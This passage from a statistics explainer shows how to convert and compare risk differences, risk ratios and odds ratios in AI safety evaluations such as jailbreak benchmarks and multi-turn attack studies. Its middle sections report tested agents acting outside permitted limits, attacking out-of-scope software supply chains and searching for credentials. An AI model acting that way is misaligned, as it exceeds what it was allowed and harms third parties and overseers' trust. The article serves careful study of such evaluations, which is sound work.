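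Reporting odds ratios would have made the effect look larger. In the cell-growing task, which showed the clearest difference, 69% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The risk ratio is 1.25 and the odds ratio is 1.79.

Hong and colleagues carried out the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Participants could also choose which tasks to attempt, and they had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce a virus, so the effects on individual tasks are hard to separate. The figure of 1.42 also depends on treating the five tasks as a sample from a wider set of similar tasks, and five tasks give little information about how much such tasks vary.

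## Checking the effect measures in published evaluation reports

Published comparisons often give a single effect measure and don't always name it. A reader can usually work out what it means in five steps:

1. Find both event rates and the number of prompts or runs behind each.
2. Identify the event, how many attempts each system had, and who or what judged the responses.
3. Name the measure: a difference between rates, a ratio of rates, a ratio of odds, or something else.
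4. Convert it into the other measures.
5. Find out which prompts the figures cover and how much weight each group of prompts has.

The fourth step matters most when a report switches between measures. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) compares attack success rates for single prompts and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker keeps trying over a conversation. It reports a roughly ninefold rise for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to nearly 25%, and a rise of more than 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from about 18% to 73%. A ninefold rise to 25% means that GPT-5.4 started at about 2.8%.

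| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn | RD (points) | RR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 25% | +22 | 9 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 | 4 | 12 |

GPT-5.4 looks more affected when measured by the risk ratio and Gemini when measured by the risk difference, while their odds ratios are about the same. Readers who saw only "ninefold" for one model and "55 points" for the other couldn't compare them.

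### Finding the denominator and the event

One run of an AI agent can contain several events. After a security incident during its own cybersecurity tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 cases of agents acting outside the limits of the tests. These came from 10 of 122 runs, so 8% of runs contained at least one case. Dividing 19 by 122 would nearly double that rate. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the cases in its 43 runs. At most nine of those runs (21%) can have contained a case, because one of the ten runs with cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing 17 by 43 would give 40%.

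A reported success rate can also leave out unfinished runs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6 Astra left some runs unfinished, its success rate over all runs was below 100%. The risk difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 100 percentage points, but neither the risk ratio nor the odds ratio is finite. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

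Some tests are too small to compare systems. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got usable information about planning attacks from all four AI platforms they tested. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests had too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't be used to compare platforms.

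A large ratio may compare costs rather than event rates. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from an AI security nonprofit, announces a "hundredfold gap" in safeguards between leading models. The gap is in the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 without finding any. The cost ratio is at least 245, but this doesn't mean that Grok fails 245 times as often. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each model, and 448 of them (30%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok. Because none were for the other two models, the risk ratio is undefined.

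The overall rate can also depend mainly on the mix of queries. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, four models gave unsafe responses to 0.93–3.35% of plain queries and 11.68–30.05% of adversarial ones. Their overall rates, 11.06% to 28.43%, are close to the adversarial rates because 94% of the queries are adversarial. Using equal numbers of plain and adversarial queries would nearly halve the overall rates.

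### Why a ratio needs a baseline rate

A developer who reports only a risk ratio leaves out how many failures there were to begin with. The risk difference is

RD = p₀ × (RR − 1)

so a risk ratio of 0.50 could mean a fall of 50 percentage points or of almost nothing. If the ratio is above 1, the largest possible rise is 1 − 1/RR, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. An attack that makes unsafe responses four times as common can therefore add at most 75 points.

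An odds ratio also sets a limit on the risk difference. The change is largest when the baseline is 1/(1 + √OR), where

RD = (√OR − 1) / (√OR + 1)

In the running example, an odds ratio of 1/9 corresponds to the fall from 75% to 25% mentioned earlier. With a baseline of 0.1%, the same odds ratio would mean a fall of less than 0.1 percentage points.

A reader who has two of the measures can often recover the missing baseline:

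p₀ = RD / (RR − 1)

p₀ = (RR − OR) / [RR × (1 − OR)]

For suite S, both formulas give 50%. The second is unreliable when events are rare, because the two ratios are almost equal and rounding them can change the answer completely.

"Percent" and "percentage points" are easy to confuse. If the baseline rate is 10%, a rise of 50 percent gives 15%, while a rise of 50 percentage points gives 60%.

### MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0

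MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, uses both a difference and a ratio in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful "seed" prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They sent each seed unchanged and then rewrote it using known jailbreak techniques.

The rate of unsafe responses was 11.08% for the plain prompts and 18.65% under attack. The benchmark's main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the safe-response rate on plain prompts minus the safe-response rate under attack, which equals the rise in the unsafe rate, 7.57 percentage points. The risk ratio is 1.68 and the odds ratio is 1.84. The paper's summary gives the gap as "7.57%", which readers could misread as a relative increase. The actual relative increase was 68%, whereas a 7.57% relative increase would bring the unsafe rate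 to only 11.92%.

#### How the grades work

Each model also gets one grade for plain prompts and another for attacks. The grades depend on S*, the model's unsafe-response rate divided by a reference model's rate. The reference is the second-best performer on plain prompts among models with up to 31 billion parameters.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Unsafe rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less |
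| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

S* is a risk ratio between two models, while the Resilience Gap is the difference between one model's unsafe rates on plain and attack prompts. A model that is already unsafe on plain prompts can therefore have a small gap. If the reference rate is 10%, a model with an unsafe rate of 20% on both kinds of prompt has a gap of zero but is graded Fair. A model whose unsafe rate rises from 1% on plain prompts to 4% on attack prompts has a gap of 3 points but is graded Very Good.

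The paper applies the same reference model to both conditions, but its formula doesn't make clear whether the denominator is that model's rate on plain prompts or its rate in the condition being graded. The choice could change a model's grade. If the reference model and another model both went from 10% to 30%, the other model would drop from Good to Poor if the denominator stayed at 10%, but remain at Good if the denominator rose to 30%. With a reference rate above one third, no model could be graded Poor, because even a model that always failed would have an S* below 3.

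The threshold for Excellent is absolute, not relative to the reference, but 264 plain prompts are too few to check whether a model meets it. The published rates imply that each model gave one response per prompt, so a single unsafe response gives a rate of 0.38%, and only a model with no unsafe responses can qualify. Even then, the upper bound on its true rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the threshold.

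#### Why some gaps are negative

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood the disguised requests, that they may have recognised the jailbreak format and refused because of it, or that the judge may have failed to decode harmful answers. Only the second explanation would mean that the models were better protected, and it could also mean that they refuse harmless requests written in the same format.

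The average gap of 7.57 points also hides a difference between small and large models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the average for the five larger models must have been close to zero. MLCommons had planned to test ten models, but two became unavailable on the hosting service. With five smaller and five larger models and the same group averages, the overall gap would have been about 10 points.

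The judge's errors make the absolute rates hard to interpret. In a validation sample of responses to jailbreaks, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but in the benchmark it flagged 18.65% of responses under attack and 11.08% of responses to plain prompts. The validation error rates can't apply to the benchmark's responses, so an analyst can't use them to correct either rate.

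#### Differences between hazards

The next table converts the results for six of the eleven hazards.

| Hazard | Plain prompts | Under attack | RD (points) | RR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
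| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.6 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The choice of measure changes how some hazards rank. Attacks had a larger effect on Non-Violent Crimes than on Child Sexual Exploitation when measured by the risk difference, but a smaller effect when measured by either ratio.

The risk ratio of 10.7 for Violent Crimes is imprecise because only three of the eight models' 192 responses to plain prompts in this category were unsafe. With six unsafe responses instead of three, the risk ratio would have been 5.3, while the risk difference would have fallen only from 15.1 to 13.5 percentage points.

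Across the eleven hazards, the rates for plain prompts span almost 19 points, but the rates under attack span less than 8. Most of the variation in the gaps therefore comes from the rates for plain prompts. If every hazard had a rate of 18.65% under attack, the gap would still be 17 points for Violent Crimes and −2 points for Sexual Content.

Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the most effect where models normally refuse most, because there is more refusal behaviour to bypass. They also note that a high baseline leaves less room for an increase, but that can't explain much here, because even for Sexual Content about 80% of responses to plain prompts were safe. Alternatively, the judge may wrongly flag a similar share of responses to disguised prompts for every hazard, which would also make the rates under attack look alike.

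#### How the choice of prompts shaped the baseline

MLCommons chose the seeds partly by how models had already responded to them. It first ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept the prompts that got at least two unsafe responses. For each hazard, it then took the 75 prompts with the highest number of safe responses, and two reviewers picked 24 of them.

The first rule removes prompts that almost every model handles safely, and the second favours prompts that most models handle safely over those that often draw unsafe responses. The selection therefore raises the baseline for hazards where models almost always refuse and lowers it for hazards where they often comply. This suits a jailbreak test, which needs harmful prompts that models usually resist. But the 11.08% baseline is not an estimate of how often these models fail on harmful prompts in general, and a different selection rule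 would have given different gaps and ratios.

Some seeds probably also passed the first rule by chance. If every prompt for a hazard had a 5% chance of an unsafe response from each of 12 models, about 12% of the prompts would still produce at least two unsafe responses. Those prompts would have failure rates of 17% or more in the screening but would average 5% in the next run. This effect, regression to the mean, may help explain why the Violent Crimes seeds failed only 1.56% of the time in the benchmark, even though each had at least two unsafe responses out of 12 in the screening. The benchmark measured the baseline with new responses, so chance results in the screening don't carry over into the Resilience Gap.

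### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models attack targets they have no permission to attack. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, put the models in simulated cybersecurity exercises with a list of permitted targets. GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage of an attack on an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two rates as 29.2% and 6.3%.

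The risk difference between Astra and Sol is 22.9 percentage points, or one additional attack for about every 4.4 runs. The risk ratio is 4.6 and the odds ratio is 6.1. The ratios for Astra against GPT-5.5 have no finite value.

Souly and colleagues used 90 scenarios to measure behaviour across the full range, and ran each one five times. If the five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 90 independent results per model. The 95% interval for the difference would then be about 12 to 34 points, which still excludes zero.

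The rates come from scenarios that the researchers designed to bring out this behaviour, with OpenAI's safeguards against it switched off. Some runs reached their length limit before the model could finish an attack, so longer runs might have raised both rates and changed the ratio. Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation to be that the models may have behaved differently if they noticed that the exercise was a simulation.

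AISI later ran a similar test on more models, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions most often. Claude Opus 4.8 often filled its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), so a risk ratio comparing the two would partly reflect how long each could keep working.

Souly and colleagues also tested a clearer instruction, which stated that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra's attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, a drop of 44 percentage points, with a risk ratio of 0.16 and an odds ratio of 0.08. But these runs used the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to go out of scope in earlier tests. If only about 29% of runs across the wider set ended in an attack, the rate there could not fall by 44 points. This experiment also doesn't show whether either ratio would hold across the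 wider set.

OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. A blog post by the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. If no task received more than one flag, the rates are 0.063% for Astra and 0.135% for Sol. The risk ratio is 0.47, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.70 if tasks are independent, but the risk difference is only −0.07 percentage points, or one fewer flag for every 1,390 tasks.

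Compared with Sol, Astra therefore misbehaved about half as often in one test and 4.6 times as often in the other. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI counted several kinds of misbehaviour in coding tasks, while AISI counted one kind of attack in difficult exercises where previous attempts had failed. Neither risk ratio describes how the two models compare in general. OpenAI's total also doesn't show how the models differed on each kind of misbehaviour. Socket notes that Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials in OpenAI's test.

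### Developers' system cards and "times more likely"

OpenAI's phrase about flags is a relative comparison. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 instead gives the rates on both harmful and harmless prompts. Those rates were enough to calculate the other measures in an earlier section. Readers given a phrase such as "half as many" also need the counts.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* describes an evaluation of the Chinese company's models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as it was then called. In tests of whether attackers could hijack AI agents, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for US models. The risk difference is 33 percentage points, the risk ratio is about 9 and the odds ratio is about 14. A journalist could report either ratio as "times more likely", so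 a reader who sees that phrase should look for the two rates.

The risk ratio and odds ratio were further apart in the same evaluation's jailbreak tests, where DeepSeek's models complied with 95–100% of harmful requests and US models with 5–12%. Comparing 95% with 12% gives a risk ratio of 8 and an odds ratio of 139. If DeepSeek's rate is 100%, the odds ratio is infinite, while the risk ratio is at most 20.

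### Odds ratios printed beside success rates

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, report raw attack success rates and odds ratios from a statistical model. They repeated the earlier multimodal red-teaming study with newer models and added Mexican Spanish. People rated each response on a five-point harmfulness scale, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

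The next table compares three models with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest success rate, 11.3%. The last three columns come from the raw rates.

| Model | Success rate | Published OR for harm ratings | OR for attack success | RR | RD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.7% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.30 | +3.4 |
| Qwen Omni | 33.4% | 6.68 | 3.9 | 3.0 | +22.1 |
| Pixtral Large | 41.2% | 9.61 | 5.5 | 3.6 | +29.9 |

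If 9.61 were a risk ratio, attacks on Pixtral would succeed 109% of the time. Treating it as an odds ratio for attack success gives 55%, which is possible but well above the actual 41.2%.

The published figure is a cumulative odds ratio. It means that the odds of a rating above any given cutoff on the harm scale are 9.61 times as high for Pixtral as for Claude, under the statistical model's assumption that this ratio is the same at every cutoff. The estimate uses the whole scale, while the attack success rate uses only the cutoff between 1 and 2. The odds ratio is also conditional on the prompt and the rater, which tends to move it away from 1.

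Both sets of figures average over languages. Pixtral's success rate was about 50% on English prompts and 32% on Spanish prompts, while Claude's was 11% on both, so the risk ratio was 4.5 in English and 2.8 in Spanish. Qwen had the highest rate in Spanish, at about 36%, although Pixtral had the highest overall. Different people rated the two languages, so part of Pixtral's lower rate in Spanish could be due to the raters. That wouldn't easily explain why Qwen overtook it, because the same nine people rated both models' Spanish responses.

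### A model reporting statement

The following statement reports the invented update on suites S, T and U in a form that readers can check. It adds a few details about how the developer ran the test.

> The developer sent 2,820 harmful prompts (1,000 from suite S, 1,000 from suite T and 820 from suite U) to the model once before the update and once after. Human reviewers marked each response as safe or unsafe without knowing which version had written it. The rate of unsafe responses fell from 50% to 10% on S, from 90% to 50% on T, and from 10% to 1.2% on U. With equal weight on each suite, it fell from 50.0% to 20.4%, a risk difference of −29.6 percentage points (95% interval −31 to −28) and a risk ratio of 0.41. The interval applies to new prompts like those in the three suites, not to other kinds of attack. On S, 405 responses changed from unsafe to safe and 5 changed from safe to unsafe.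 The developer has not yet measured whether the updated model refuses more harmless requests.

The rates for each suite let readers apply their own weights. For example, a company whose users mostly send requests like those in U could give U more weight and get the fall from 14.8% to 2.9% shown in an earlier table. The statement leaves out the odds ratio because readers can calculate it from the rates, and because reporting it would take two values, 0.11 within each suite and 0.26 for the equally weighted mix.

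If the developer has room for only one sentence, it could write that unsafe responses fell from 1,482 to 610 on the same 2,820 harmful prompts. A reader can use those three numbers to calculate the two overall rates and every measure that depends only on those rates.
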